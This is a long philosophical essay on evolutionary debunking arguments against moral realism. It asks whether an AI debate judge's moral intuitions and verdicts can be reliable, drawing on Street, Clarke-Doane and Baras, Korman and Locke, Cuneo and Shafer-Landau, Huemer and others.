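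He grants that this involves some luck, but thinks realism is more plausible with one coincidence than with many. He also doubts that selection could have favoured anything other than survival and reproduction. He suspects that our other evolved abilities, such as mathematical reasoning, also depend on this kind of luck. If the goodness of survival is also a necessary truth, then neither half of the coincidence could easily have been different. These are fair points when comparing theories, since every theory leaves something unexplained. But anyone who wants to rely on the students' answers still has to know whether the textbook is right.

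A further argument is meant to show that third-factor replies fail altogether:

1. A belief loses its justification if we can't accept either that the fact that makes it true explains it, or that a third factor explains both the belief and the fact.
2. Realists who offer third factors have conceded, at least for the sake of argument, that moral facts don't explain moral beliefs.
3. They can't consistently claim that a third factor explains their beliefs in the most basic moral principles.
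4. So they should give up those beliefs, along with every moral belief that rests on them.
5. Their replies depend on moral beliefs, so the replies fail.

The example of the mother and her baby shows why someone might accept the third step. Unless survival is good, the fact that food keeps the baby alive doesn't explain why she ought to feed it. Selection may explain why people believe that survival is good, but on a realist view it didn't make survival good. If the principle that survival is good is basic, nothing else made it true either, so no factor can explain both why it is true and why people believe it.

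Realists will probably reject the first step, which sets a demanding standard. Basic principles of logic may not have a deeper explanation either, and few people would give them up for that reason. Even if the argument doesn't refute the realist, it shows how little a third factor explains. A third factor leaves open the harder of Schechter's two questions, how people came to hold true principles.

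### What a third factor would do for debate

Suppose one of these replies works. Vavova says that third-factor accounts directly vindicate only "one or two" moral beliefs, though she thinks that may be enough to begin a fuller vindication. A debate verdict depends on a particular leaf claim, so we need to know which questions those one or two beliefs would settle. The table applies the three premises to three sample questions.

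| Question for debate | Survival is good | Pain is bad for the sufferer | Mental capacities guarantee rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong to cause someone gratuitous pain? | Partly covered, since injuries threaten survival | Mostly covered | Covered if the rights include one against torture |
| Do we owe distant strangers as much help as neighbours? | Not covered, or favours neighbours | Covers the stranger's pain, but not who should relieve it | Covers the stranger's rights, but not whether they include help from us |
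| Is it good to create a new person who would be happy? | Depends on whether reproduction counts as good | Covers the person's pleasures once they exist | Not covered, since nobody has the capacities yet |

Even for gratuitous pain, the easiest case, Skarsaune's premise isn't enough to support a moral verdict. He explicitly distinguishes the claim that pain is bad for the person who suffers it from the claim that it is bad in a way that gives everyone a reason to prevent it. A judge needs something like the second claim to conclude that other people shouldn't cause the pain. The extra step is small and few people would dispute it, but for the same reason hardly anyone needs two AI systems to debate whether torturing people for fun is wrong.

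In the case of distant strangers, the premises support what Alice and Bob already agree on, namely that the stranger's pain is bad for the stranger, that the stranger's survival is good, and that the stranger has rights. The judge can't tell from this whether a neighbour has a stronger claim to help. Enoch's premise may even favour Bob, since selection gave people a preference for those nearby, and Enoch's explanation gives us some reason to trust the beliefs that selection encouraged. The evolutionary argument used the same influence of selection to cast doubt on Bob's intuition, so that influence supports Bob's view if the third-factor reply succeeds and weakens his evidence if it fails. The reply would also lend some support to favouring one's own group over outsiders, which most realists would not welcome.

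Vavova thinks we should be uneasy about feeling more for the nearby needy than for the distant needy, because we can't find a satisfying moral difference between the two groups. She says we could notice this without knowing anything about evolution. Alice could give that reason in the debate, but it is a moral argument, and Bob would answer that special ties are the difference. The judge can't learn from a third factor which of them is right.

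The question about creating people is whether it makes things better to create someone who would have a happy life. Some people think it does, because the life would contain a great deal of good. Others think we should make existing people happy, but that nobody loses anything if we don't create a new person. If Enoch's premise is only that survival is good, it doesn't decide between these views, because someone who never exists doesn't fail to survive. If the premise is that reproductive success is good, it comes close to assuming the first view. People who hold the second view would dispute that premise, and could add that we would expect the descendants of successful reproducers to believe it.

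General reliability can hide this difference between easy and contested questions. Suppose a judge faces 100 moral claims. Nearly everyone agrees on 80 of them, and the judge gets 76 of those right. The other 20 are contested, and there the judge does no better than chance and gets 10 right. The judge is right about 86% of the claims overall, but capable debaters will grant each other the easy claims and narrow their dispute to one of the contested 20, where the judge's intuition provides no evidence.

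A realist could look for a third factor that also covers the contested claims, but the explanation would probably have to rest on a premise that one of the debaters disputes.

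## Replies that reject the demand or one of its premises

Third-factor replies accept that realists should explain why moral beliefs match moral facts. Other realists deny that lacking this explanation is a problem, or reject one of the assumptions that make the match hard to explain. Pickering (2020), in *Why Answer the Epistemic Challenge?*, doubts that philosophers have given a good reason to want the explanation. People won't abandon their moral convictions for lack of it, and Pickering thinks it is always more reasonable to keep ordinary convictions than to drop them because of the challenge.

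That may be true of convictions people already have, but a donor who consults a debate hasn't made up their mind and wants to know whether to rely on the answer. Pickering also grants that we may come to doubt our judgement on particular matters, such as a question of justice that affects our best friends. Whether a neighbour's suffering matters more than a stranger's is much like that question.

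### Safety and sensitivity

A missing explanation of reliability, which Clarke-Doane distinguishes from a missing justification, might not undermine a belief at all. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, defend a principle about what can. If some information isn't evidence that a belief is false, it can undermine the belief only by giving us reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive. Roughly:

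- A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false.
- A belief is safe if the person could not easily have had a false belief on that question or a similar one.

Both definitions hold the person's method fixed. Suppose a grandmother sees her grandson and judges that he is well. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him at home and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed he was well. But she would have relied on their word and not on her eyes, so this possibility is no reason to distrust what she sees.

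Joyce's pill fits the principle. It would have made you believe that Napoleon lost even if he had won, so your belief isn't sensitive. Evolution looks similar, because it would have given us many of our moral beliefs whether or not they were true. Clarke-Doane and Baras think the comparison fails because a basic moral principle, if true at all, could not have been false, whereas Napoleon could have won.

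A basic moral principle connects a natural description with a moral one, for example "any act that causes gratuitous pain is wrong". To work out what would have happened if something had been different, philosophers usually consider the possible situations most like the actual one in which it is different. If gratuitous pain could not have been fine, there are no such situations, and on a standard view any claim about what would have happened if it had been fine is trivially true. One such claim is that I would not have believed it was wrong, so my belief is sensitive however I came to hold it.

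This makes sensitivity very easy to satisfy, and some philosophers reject the standard view for that reason. Clarke-Doane and Baras have a second answer. If we can sensibly ask what we would have believed had the basic moral principles been different, we can ask the same about the principles that connect conscious experience with the brain. It seems our beliefs would have stayed the same there too. If this undermined our moral beliefs, it would undermine a great many others.

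Beliefs about particular people and actions pass the test more convincingly. If Hitler had not been wicked, he would have behaved differently, and people would have noticed. This holds even if wickedness itself has no effects, because the behaviour that makes someone wicked does have effects.

### Beliefs that are hard to avoid

A true belief can be unsafe because the facts could easily have been different, or because the person could easily have believed something else. Basic moral principles, if true, could not easily have been false. A strong evolutionary explanation of a belief may show that people could not easily have lacked it. For example, natural selection works against parents who don't feed their children, so people could hardly have ended up without the belief that feeding one's children is good. If that belief is true, it is therefore safe.

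So critics who show that selection made a belief almost inevitable also help to show that the belief is safe if it is true. Darwin's imaginary bee-people couldn't easily have doubted that they should kill their brothers, but if they are wrong about that, their belief is unsafe because it is actually false. Like Vavova's principle, Clarke-Doane and Baras's principle may entitle people to keep their moral beliefs without showing which ones are true.

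The defence also covers only beliefs that would have been hard to avoid. Clarke-Doane and Baras accept that if the causes of our moral beliefs could easily have been different, we have reason to doubt that the beliefs are safe. They quote three critics who argue that cultures under similar pressures can easily develop different moral systems, each of which holds a society together. A judge who shares Sidgwick's view of neighbours might have shared Singer's if educated differently. That judge's belief that feeding one's children is good may be safe while the belief about neighbours is not.

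### Learning that the facts played no part

Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, say that this defence comes too late, because realists have already conceded that the moral facts neither explain their moral beliefs nor depend on them. They argue that learning this about a belief is enough to undermine it, whether or not the belief is safe and sensitive. They don't accuse realists of begging the question, since everyone has to trust some beliefs without independent proof.

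They support this with imagined cases. In one, Lois, like Lutz's Connie, gets a belief from a hypnotist. She has a strong intuition that Goldbach's conjecture is true (every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes), then discovers that the hypnotist tossed a coin to decide whether to give her that intuition or the opposite one. If the conjecture is true, it is necessarily true, so her belief is trivially sensitive. She should clearly still give it up. Clarke-Doane and Baras can agree that she should, because her belief is unsafe, since the coin could have landed the other way. But the case shows that trivial sensitivity is not enough to justify keeping a belief.

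The case of Jack is meant to show the same about safety. Some Martians tell Jack that protons cause a certain kind of streak in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible. They have never studied physics but like the sound of the word "proton". A deep law of Martian psychology makes them like it, so they could not easily have told him anything else. The laws of physics also make it hard for anything else to cause the streaks. When Jack learns where his belief came from, he could reason that it is safe because it is true and he could not easily have believed otherwise, but it would be absurd to keep the belief on that basis.

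Clarke-Doane and Baras discuss a similar case. Jan uses a computer to find out which numbers are prime, and learns that it got stuck and called each of the last ten numbers prime. All ten are prime. They couldn't have been anything else, and the stuck machine would not have called them anything else. But Jan could easily have typed in 15, and the machine would have called that prime too. His beliefs are unsafe because his method could easily have given him a false belief on a similar question. Jack probably would have believed the Martians about other particles too, so his beliefs may be unsafe for the same reason.

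It works less well for Korman and Locke's third case. Neora believes by intuition in an all-powerful deity. She learns that she lives in a computer simulation whose designers could produce conscious inhabitants only by giving them this belief. She couldn't easily have lacked the belief, and nothing could easily have stopped an all-powerful deity from existing. To call her belief unsafe, we would have to describe her method broadly, perhaps as believing whatever keeps the simulation running. But then a critic can describe our method of forming moral beliefs as believing whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and that method could produce many false ones.

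Clarke-Doane and Baras admit that nobody has a settled account of how to distinguish one method of forming beliefs from another, and that our moral beliefs will be safe on some descriptions of the method and unsafe on others. But they maintain that the absence of moral facts from the explanation of our beliefs is not by itself a reason to prefer a description that makes them unsafe. They also suspect that our intuitions about such cases come from ordinary ones, such as hallucinating a glass of water, where the lack of any connection with real water matters because hallucinations are unreliable. In their view, an unconnected belief that is safe and sensitive is better than a connected one that isn't.

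The disagreement is over whether we may use a belief to show that the belief itself is safe. Clarke-Doane asks how information could oblige us to give up beliefs while we still think they are bound to be true. Korman and Locke reply that the information removes our reasons for thinking so, because those reasons included the beliefs themselves. Their reply seems right about Jack and Neora. Whether it is right about morality depends on what general rule explains those cases, and that rule is hard to state.

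Not every belief needs an explanation that includes the fact believed. When you see a fire in a fireplace and infer that smoke is leaving the chimney, the smoke doesn't explain your belief. Korman and Locke tentatively suggest that some facts about the same subject must explain the belief or depend on it. Your belief meets this condition because earlier facts about smoke and chimneys explain it. But a belief about tomorrow's sunset seems to be about the future as well as about sunsets, and no facts about the future explain it. *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke* distinguishes two readings of the condition and argues that one is implausible and the other does not undermine nonnaturalist realism.

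Korman and Locke also deny that a third factor would help. Suppose Jack learns that someone has fired a proton through the chamber, and infers from what the Martians told him that there is now a streak. The proton explains both the streak and his belief in it, but he still has no good reason to trust the Martians. A realist who says that moral facts are inert therefore has to dispute the rule. If the rule is correct, the judge's moral beliefs lose their support before the debate begins.

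### When the verdict could have gone the other way

Even if Clarke-Doane and Baras are right and a judge's basic moral beliefs are safe, the verdict may still be unsafe. We can call a verdict safe if a debate run in the same way could not easily have produced a false verdict on that question or a similar one.

The judge in the debate about the stranger and the neighbour might safely believe both that suffering is bad and that people owe something to those close to them. But the judge has to weigh one against the other to reach a verdict, and the result may depend on which debater spoke last, an effect that experiments can measure. The moral fact doesn't change with the speaking order, so if Alice would win with one order and Bob with the other, and their answers contradict each other, one of the verdicts would be false. Whichever verdict we got, we could easily have got a false one, so we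 can conclude that the verdict is unsafe without knowing who is right.

The same reasoning applies to a change of judge. Suppose developers pick judges and speaking orders at random, and Alice wins 70% of the time. A single verdict then has a 70% chance of being correct if her answer is true and a 30% chance if Bob's is. In general, if one side wins a share *p* of the debates on a question, a verdict's chance of being correct is either *p* or 1 − *p*, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. If Alice won every time, the verdicts would be either all correct or all wrong.

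Some elements of chance are harmless. Korman and Locke describe someone who opens a reputable encyclopedia at random and reads that the philosopher David Hume was born in 1711. This person could easily have opened another page and learned nothing about Hume, but could not easily have learned a false date. Similarly, choosing at random which question to debate does no harm, but choosing the judge at random is a problem if the judges disagree.

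Developers could remove this variation by always using the same AI judge and speaking order. The verdict on a given question could then not easily have been different, but the same was true of the answers from Jan's stuck computer. A judge that always favoured the more impartial answer would still be wrong whenever that answer was wrong, even if it was right on similar questions.

Learning that a verdict is unsafe doesn't always make it worthless. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine a mad scientist who rolled a die and would have put your brain in a vat if it hadn't landed on six, which it did. You could easily have had false beliefs about your hands, but once you know how the die landed, you needn't doubt that you have hands. Likewise, if we knew that a debate had drawn the best available judge, we could ignore what worse judges would have decided. But for a disputed moral leaf claim, we would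 need a way to recognise the best judge without first knowing the answer.

### Truths about moral concepts

A different reply rejects the idea that, as far as our concepts go, morality could have been about almost anything. Street holds that nothing in the bare concept of value rules out survival being bad or our children's lives being worthless. If so, evolution would have needed a great deal of luck to steer us towards the one true moral system among so many possible ones. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, answer that anything that counts as a moral system for beings like us has to include certain claims. Their examples include these:

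- It is wrong to humiliate people simply for pleasure.
- It is wrong to break a promise that someone is relying on simply because keeping it is inconvenient.
- There is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and costs very little.
- Other people's interests are sometimes morally weightier than our own.

"Wrong" here means wrong in one respect, so other considerations could still outweigh it. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau call these claims moral fixed points and argue that they are conceptual truths. Just as the nature of the concept "bachelor" ensures that no bachelor is married, the nature of the concept "wrong" ensures that it applies to humiliating people for fun. They regard concepts as abstract things that don't depend on anyone's thoughts, so on their view these truths don't depend on people's attitudes.

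They give four signs of a conceptual truth: it is necessary, it helps to mark out a subject, people who understand it find its denial bewildering, and we can know it just by understanding the concepts involved. On their view, someone who denies the fixed points either lacks a moral concept or fails to grasp what it implies.

This would explain why a judge's intuitions about such claims tend to be correct, since understanding the word "wrong" partly consists in being able to recognise clear cases of wrongness. Even Lutz, who denies that intuition can give us knowledge of inert moral facts, allows that we can know how our concepts are related. Critics could ask whether evolution also shaped our sense of which claims are conceptual truths. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reply that this sense is part of a general ability to reason, like the ability to do set theory, and has proved reliable on many other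 subjects.

Ingram, in *The Moral Fixed Points*, doubts that any substantive moral claims are conceptual truths. Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, explain the doubt with a religious example. A Christian might think that no faith counts as Christianity unless it includes the claim that God rewards benevolence. It doesn't follow that God rewards benevolence, since there may be no God. At most, it is a conceptual truth that if God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. Similarly, it may be a conceptual truth only that if anything is wrong, killing people for fun is wrong.

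This gap is a worry even for a realist, who already believes that some things are wrong. Evers and Streumer describe an "anti-moralist" whose concept of "wrong-anti" guides his actions and his blame just as "wrong" guides ours. He takes it to be a conceptual truth that it is wrong-anti to stop people from killing for fun. If we say that he should use our concept, he can reply that we should-anti use his. Standard realists say that some actions really are wrong and none are wrong-anti. But if understanding a concept and knowing the natural facts were enough to establish wrongness, the same would seem to hold for wrongness-anti. Both sides could then be right about their own concepts and still disagree about what to do. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau explicitly leave open why we should care about morality rather than some rival system.

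In practice, hardly anyone is an anti-moralist, and a judge who competently applies the ordinary concept of wrongness would be good enough for many easy cases. The table applies the proposal to four possible leaf claims.

| Leaf claim | Could moral concepts settle it? |
|---|---|
| It is wrong in one respect to humiliate a stranger for fun | Yes, if there are any moral fixed points |
| There is some moral reason to save a distant child when this is very easy and costs almost nothing | Probably, since the fixed point about easy help doesn't mention distance |
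| A neighbour's suffering matters no more than a stranger's | Probably not, since people who understand the claim disagree about it |
| It is right to break a promise to a friend in order to spare a stranger greater pain | No, since the fixed point covers only promises broken for convenience |

The second claim would help Alice, but Bob can accept it and still say that neighbours come first. As for the third claim, neither debater's position is bewildering. Sidgwick and Singer had different outlooks, but neither was confused about the word "moral".

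Perhaps one of them overlooked something, because conceptual truths needn't be obvious. One of Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's examples is that a justified true belief may fall short of knowledge, which many philosophers accepted only after seeing counterexamples. Debate might be good at discovering such truths, since each side has a reason to look for cases the other missed. But if Alice persuaded the judge that equal concern for strangers is part of the very concept of morality, Bob could accept that definition and ask why he should follow morality in that sense, so his original question about whom to help would still be open.

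### Moral facts with effects

Naturalist realists hold that moral facts are natural facts, or consist in them, so they deny that moral facts are causally inert. Nicholas Sturgeon argued that a less depraved man would not have done what Hitler did. Richard Boyd identified moral goodness with a cluster of things, such as friendship and cooperation, that satisfy important human needs and tend to support one another. Peter Railton proposed, roughly, that what is morally right is what people would rationally approve of if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally.

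On such a view, the reliability challenge for ethics looks more like the one for medicine or economics, where the facts leave evidence. If hunger is bad because it frustrates people's needs, then the fact that makes it bad also makes people ill, and others see this and write about it. AI systems learn from this writing, and the debaters can cite it to the judge. If hunger met people's needs instead, all of this evidence would have been different. Korman and Locke accept that this kind of realism survives their argument, because the moral facts would then be among the facts that explain our moral beliefs.

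Naturalists have to say which natural facts are the moral ones. Railton's proposal counts a stranger's interests equally, so adopting it settles much of the debate in Alice's favor before it begins. Bob could propose instead that what is right depends on the needs of people who have ties to one another. Both proposals refer to natural facts that have effects, so we can't tell which is correct by checking for effects. Philosophers often test such proposals against their intuitions about cases. Korman and Locke, in *Evolutionary Debunking and Moral Relativism*, say that naturalist accounts tend to have very counterintuitive moral implications. If we reject an account for that reason, we are relying on moral intuitions again.

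Street raised a related problem for naturalists like Boyd. A community with different values might use "good" for a different natural property, and nothing independent of both communities' attitudes would make either use better. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts the naturalist's answer to this. As Boyd pointed out, each community would still be talking about something that doesn't depend on its beliefs, so both could have moral knowledge in their own terms. But Clarke-Doane thinks the real problem is practical, because two communities could know and agree on all the facts about both properties and still face the question of which property to act on.

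Each debate verdict could be good evidence about the property that its judge calls "mattering", but a donor who learned this would still have to decide where to send the money. Clarke-Doane argues that this problem affects any view on which moral claims state facts, so a realist can't avoid it by holding that the facts are nonnatural.

Even if everyone agreed on which natural facts are the moral ones, the judge would still have to respond to those facts rather than to others that usually accompany them. Suppose what matters is how much people suffer. Vivid descriptions of suffering often come from people who have suffered or seen others suffer, so a judge moved by vividness will often be right. But in a debate, Alice can describe mild pain vividly, and Bob can describe terrible pain in a dull list of figures. Suffering and vividness are both natural facts that can influence the judge. For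 the verdict to be evidence about suffering, the judge's opinion has to change when the amount of suffering changes and stay much the same when only the description does.

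## Whether argument can correct the intuitions it starts from

A vivid description can mislead a judge, but the judge can allow for this once a debater points it out. Debate offers many chances for such corrections because each side gains by finding weak points in what the judge has accepted. A judge's opinion after hearing both sides may therefore be more reliable than the intuitions it started from. How much more reliable depends on whether moral reasoning can add anything those intuitions didn't already contain.

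### Reasoning as a by-product

Natural selection favoured general abilities, such as spotting patterns and drawing inferences, which people much later applied to quantum physics. Some realists think people discovered moral truths in the same way. McKay's *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* (2023) discusses a version of this view by William FitzPatrick, who calls such thinking autonomous. He means that it follows the standards of a developed method of inquiry, whatever selection inclined our ancestors to believe.

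FitzPatrick's example is the Taliban's treatment of girls. If someone asks why we think it is wrong, we say that it is cruel and demeaning and deprives girls of central human goods for arbitrary reasons. In FitzPatrick's view, we believe the treatment is wrong because it is wrong and we have recognised what makes it so. A realist who holds that moral facts cause nothing can accept that people noticed the cruelty, but not that the wrongness of the treatment caused their belief.

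Derek Parfit argued similarly in *On What Matters* (2011) that just as selection made cheetahs fast, it made humans good at responding to reasons, and that humans could then use this ability to find truths that had been no use to their ancestors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, explain why selection might produce more reasoning ability than our ancestors needed. They describe reason as a package that selection couldn't divide, in a passage quoted in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015). On their view, if our ancestors had lacked the reasoning ability that later let humans do advanced mathematics and grasp moral truths, they would also have lacked abilities they needed to survive. If so, grasping moral truths needn't be the extraordinary fluke that Street took it to be.

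We have good evidence that the package includes the ability to do physics, since physicists' predictions come true. Nobody has a similar test for ethics, so the argument shows that people could possibly recognise moral truths but gives little reason to think they do.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer apply the argument to Sidgwick's principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view of the universe". They trust an intuition if it seems self-evident on careful reflection, other careful thinkers independently agree, and no evolutionary or similar process unrelated to truth plausibly explains it. They think Sidgwick's principle meets these conditions but egoism, the view that each person has reason to promote only their own good, doesn't.

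Crisp (2025), in a paper also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, replies that egoism escapes the evolutionary objection at least as well. Selection would have favoured creatures that cared about themselves and their relatives, which is neither pure egoism nor pure impartiality. An egoist can add that arithmetic was useful to our ancestors too, and we still believe that 7 + 5 = 12. Crisp also doubts the claimed agreement among careful thinkers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu writers, but those traditions mostly tie kindness to people's roles or to returning favours, not to an impersonal principle. He suspects that most rational people would find it self-evident that they owe more to their own children.

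### What consistency can repair

Some moral mistakes come from confusion, which argument is good at removing. Crisp gives the example of someone who denies that there is any reason to produce the greatest happiness, because doing so might cause an injustice. We can ask this person to compare two actions that cause the same injustice but produce different amounts of happiness. Crisp thinks no reasonable person could then deny that there is a reason to prefer the one that produces more. The objector had mistaken a good objection to the claim that only happiness matters for an objection to the claim that happiness matters at all.

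Argument can also bring together opinions that a judge has kept apart. Suppose a judge is 90% sure that equal pains matter equally whoever feels them, and 60% sure that a neighbour's pain matters more than a stranger's equal pain. Alice points out that these can't both be true. If the judge had treated the two opinions as unrelated, three possibilities remain:

- Only the first is true: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
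- Only the second is true: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
- Neither is true: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

These add up to 0.46, so the judge should now be about 78% sure of the first opinion (0.36 ÷ 0.46) and 13% sure of the second. Alice has changed the judge's mind about neighbours without offering any new evidence about neighbours or pain.

A second judge might start with the same two figures reversed. The same calculation leaves this judge 78% sure that the neighbour's pain matters more. Both judges have reasoned correctly and are now consistent, but they disagree more than before. Removing the inconsistency brings a judge closer to the truth only if the judge was initially more confident in the true opinion than in the other.

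People don't always reason this carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* raises the possibility that people make moral judgements emotionally and find reasons for them afterwards, which would challenge the idea of autonomous moral reflection. Debate may help, since an opponent will look for flaws that the judge doesn't want to find. But a debater who finds one still has to appeal to something else the judge believes.

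This is the difficulty behind Street's point that reflection can test evaluative judgements only against other evaluative judgements. McKay develops it into an argument against FitzPatrick: we can't begin to reflect on whether an action is wrong without some idea of what makes actions wrong. If that idea came from earlier reflection, the earlier reflection needed a starting point too. Eventually we reach tendencies that came before any reflection, such as the tendency to form the concept of guilt and apply it to certain people, and evolution shaped these tendencies. FitzPatrick suggests that emotional experience and the right training can improve our starting points. McKay answers that emotions are as clearly an evolutionary inheritance as anything, and that we would already need some grasp of moral truth to know which training was right.

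McKay compares the realist to a scientist whose incompetent assistants give him inaccurate data and assure him that careful reflection will lead him to the right conclusions anyway. The scientist might still learn something from the data by using what he knows from other experiments, but McKay thinks a moral reasoner has no other experiments to use. FitzPatrick objects that this assumes our moral beliefs are mostly wrong. McKay replies that the argument assumes only that our starting points are probably misleading, and concludes from this that our considered beliefs are unreliable.

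The comparison fits best if the data are bad throughout. Scientists often clean up partly bad data by looking for readings that don't fit the rest, which works when most readings are roughly right and the mistakes are scattered. If one badly calibrated instrument took all the readings, they may fit together perfectly and still be wrong. Moral argument similarly seems able to expose a prejudice that a person's own principles condemn, but not an error that those principles share.

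Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made a similar objection to reflective equilibrium in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagine someone whose considered judgements include a duty to occasionally kill people at random. This person could adjust his principles and judgements until they fitted together, make no mistakes, and still believe in the duty. We could require people to start from reasonable judgements, but we would then need an account of what makes a starting judgement reasonable, which the method doesn't provide. If this person were the judge in a debate, two perfect debaters would help him work out what the duty implied.

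McKay doesn't think the same doubt extends to mathematics and science, because ancestors who were badly wrong about quantities or causes tended to die sooner. Scarfone (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction*, borrows the folk/theoretical distinction from the natural sciences to explain how some moral judgements might escape an influence that undermines others. But physicists had experiments to correct many of people's untaught ideas about motion, whereas moral theorists have to correct moral judgements using other moral judgements.

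A realist might look instead for intuitions that selection never shaped, such as the belief that all people have equal worth. McKay thinks this makes things worse. Reliable abilities usually spread because they help the creatures that have them, so an intuition that selection didn't shape lacks the usual explanation of why it would be reliable. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that belief in equal worth comes from general reasoning, which selection did make reliable. They would then have to show that general reasoning can supply moral premises as well as draw conclusions from them.

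They do think reason can rule out some ways of caring about people. *The Point of View of the Universe*, a review of their later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, mentions their view that it is irrational to care less about a benefit merely because it comes later. Alice could ask why distance in space should count if distance in time doesn't, and Bob would have to find a difference or revise his view. But his case rests on ties between people, and the judge can't tell from general reasoning whether favoring someone because of such ties is as arbitrary as favoring a benefit because it comes sooner.

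### The spread of liberal values

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) argues that history provides evidence of moral insight. Over many centuries, societies have moved towards what he calls liberal values: the moral equality of persons, respect for the dignity of individuals, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery, nearly all within roughly the past two hundred years. Women gained the vote, empires broke up, and about half the world's countries became democracies. Huemer thinks that so many changes in one direction need an explanation, and that the best one is that liberal values are correct and people have gradually recognised this.

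He thinks evolution can't explain the trend, whichever way its defenders turn:

- If liberal values always helped people reproduce, they should have appeared long before recorded history.
- If they never did, evolution explains the illiberal values of the past but not the liberal ones that replaced them.
- If they began to help only recently, people's genes would have had to change impossibly fast. No gene for racism died out in the 1960s.

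Culture explains why someone who grows up today thinks slavery is wrong, but in Huemer's view it doesn't explain why so many cultures changed in the same direction on so many issues.

His own explanation requires very little insight from any one person. In each generation, a few people are slightly less biased than those around them and have slightly more insight. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, whose promises he thought couldn't be trusted. Once people had accepted Locke's position, later reformers could more easily extend toleration to atheists.

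Huemer also explains how an injustice could account for anything if moral facts have no effects:

1. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people were likely to come to regard it as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust.
5. So people were likely to abolish slavery.

The injustice of slavery makes abolition predictable without causing it. But the first step of Huemer's explanation assumes that people can recognise moral truths, which is what realists must explain to meet the reliability challenge. Huemer then appeals to the comparison with mathematics, which doesn't explain how people come to know either moral or mathematical truths.

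The evidence of convergence is also weaker than it looks, because the societies didn't change independently. The dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) compares liberal values to neckties. Important people wear ties in France, Russia, China and Nigeria, but nobody concludes that ties are objectively the right thing to wear, because countries copied them from one another. Values also spread through conquest, trade, imitation and diplomacy, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together. The issues weren't independent either, since campaigners for one group's rights borrowed arguments from campaigners for another's. So a hundred countries that agree on eight issues provide far fewer than eight hundred separate pieces of evidence.

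The trend also has explanations that don't mention moral truth. People had condemned slavery long before abolition succeeded, and wage labour helped by giving employers an alternative. McKay suggests that equal access to education and property may have spread partly because it made societies richer. And once some people have claimed a right, others can demand it too by asking what makes their case different. Consistency can then extend rights to more people even if nobody has detected a moral fact. A realist can accept all of these causes and add moral insight as another, but the more these causes explain, the less the trend supports realism.

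Huemer's mechanism also depends on reformers being more capable than their opponents, which need not be true in AI debate. He says that reformers come across better because only people who are more rational and less biased than average see through their society's errors. In AI debate, the two sides can be copies of one model, so the copy that defends the old view is just as capable. The reformers' side would then have an advantage only if its arguments were better in themselves.

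Even if Huemer is right about the past, his process takes centuries, and people who rely on a verdict can't wait that long. At any given moment, even the most enlightened judge may be in Locke's position. Huemer lists the preference for charities in one's own country among the group loyalties that remain, so he would probably expect the trend to favour Alice. Bob could reply that some changes go too far, and the trend alone can't show whether the next one would.

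### Debunking an intuition inside a debate

Alice could also attack the judge's intuition directly, by arguing that the judge favours the neighbour only because humans evolved to favour their own group. Philosophers call this selective or local debunking. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, mention versions aimed at egoism, at the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and at the belief that animals matter less than humans. Unlike Street's argument, a local one leaves other moral beliefs standing, so a debater can go on using them as premises. Alice's argument might go like this:

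1. The judge favours the neighbour because of a general tendency to favour one's own group.
2. That tendency has no connection with what matters morally.
3. The judge has no other good reason to favour the neighbour.
4. So the judge should set the intuition aside.

The first step is an empirical claim, so the debaters can look for evidence. Alice might describe the case again with a neighbour who is just as close to the judge but has a different accent or religion. If the judge's concern shrinks, group membership was influencing it. Bob can't easily defend that influence, because he appealed to the ties between neighbours.

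The second step is harder to establish. If belonging to the same community really is a reason to help someone, people who tend to favour members of their community are responding to a reason. Alice can call this tendency a bias only if she assumes that community isn't such a reason, which Bob denies. She could say instead that people would have the tendency whether or not community mattered, but an argument of that form also applies to beliefs she needs.

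Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, makes this objection to de Lazari-Radek and Singer. Their principle of impartiality requires us to give everyone's good equal weight, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. To decide whom to help, they need to add something like the claim that suffering is bad, and few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation. If such an explanation discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, and the principle then has no goods to weigh. If that belief can be defended despite its evolutionary explanation, then such an explanation isn't enough to discredit partiality.

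Bob could make Kahane's reply, or he could debunk impartiality in turn. He might say that people who trade with strangers profit from believing that strangers matter, or that religions that welcomed outsiders gained more followers. Kahane warns equally against such speculative stories and against confident claims that evolution couldn't have produced some belief. He notices that philosophers' opinions about which moral views evolution can explain tend to match the moral views they already hold. Dale and Saad expect sophisticated AI systems to generate debunking arguments easily. A judge who hates the thought of being prejudiced might then accept a charge of group bias even if the explanation behind it is poorly supported.

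Dale and Saad are interested in which values developers should give AI systems. They suggest that debunking arguments could rule out candidate values whose origins discredit them. The arguments could also change the weight developers give different values, or lower developers' confidence enough that they have to take seriously some views they had dismissed. For example, people might be biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors. If that bias were the only reason for ignoring digital minds' preferences, developers would have to reconsider.

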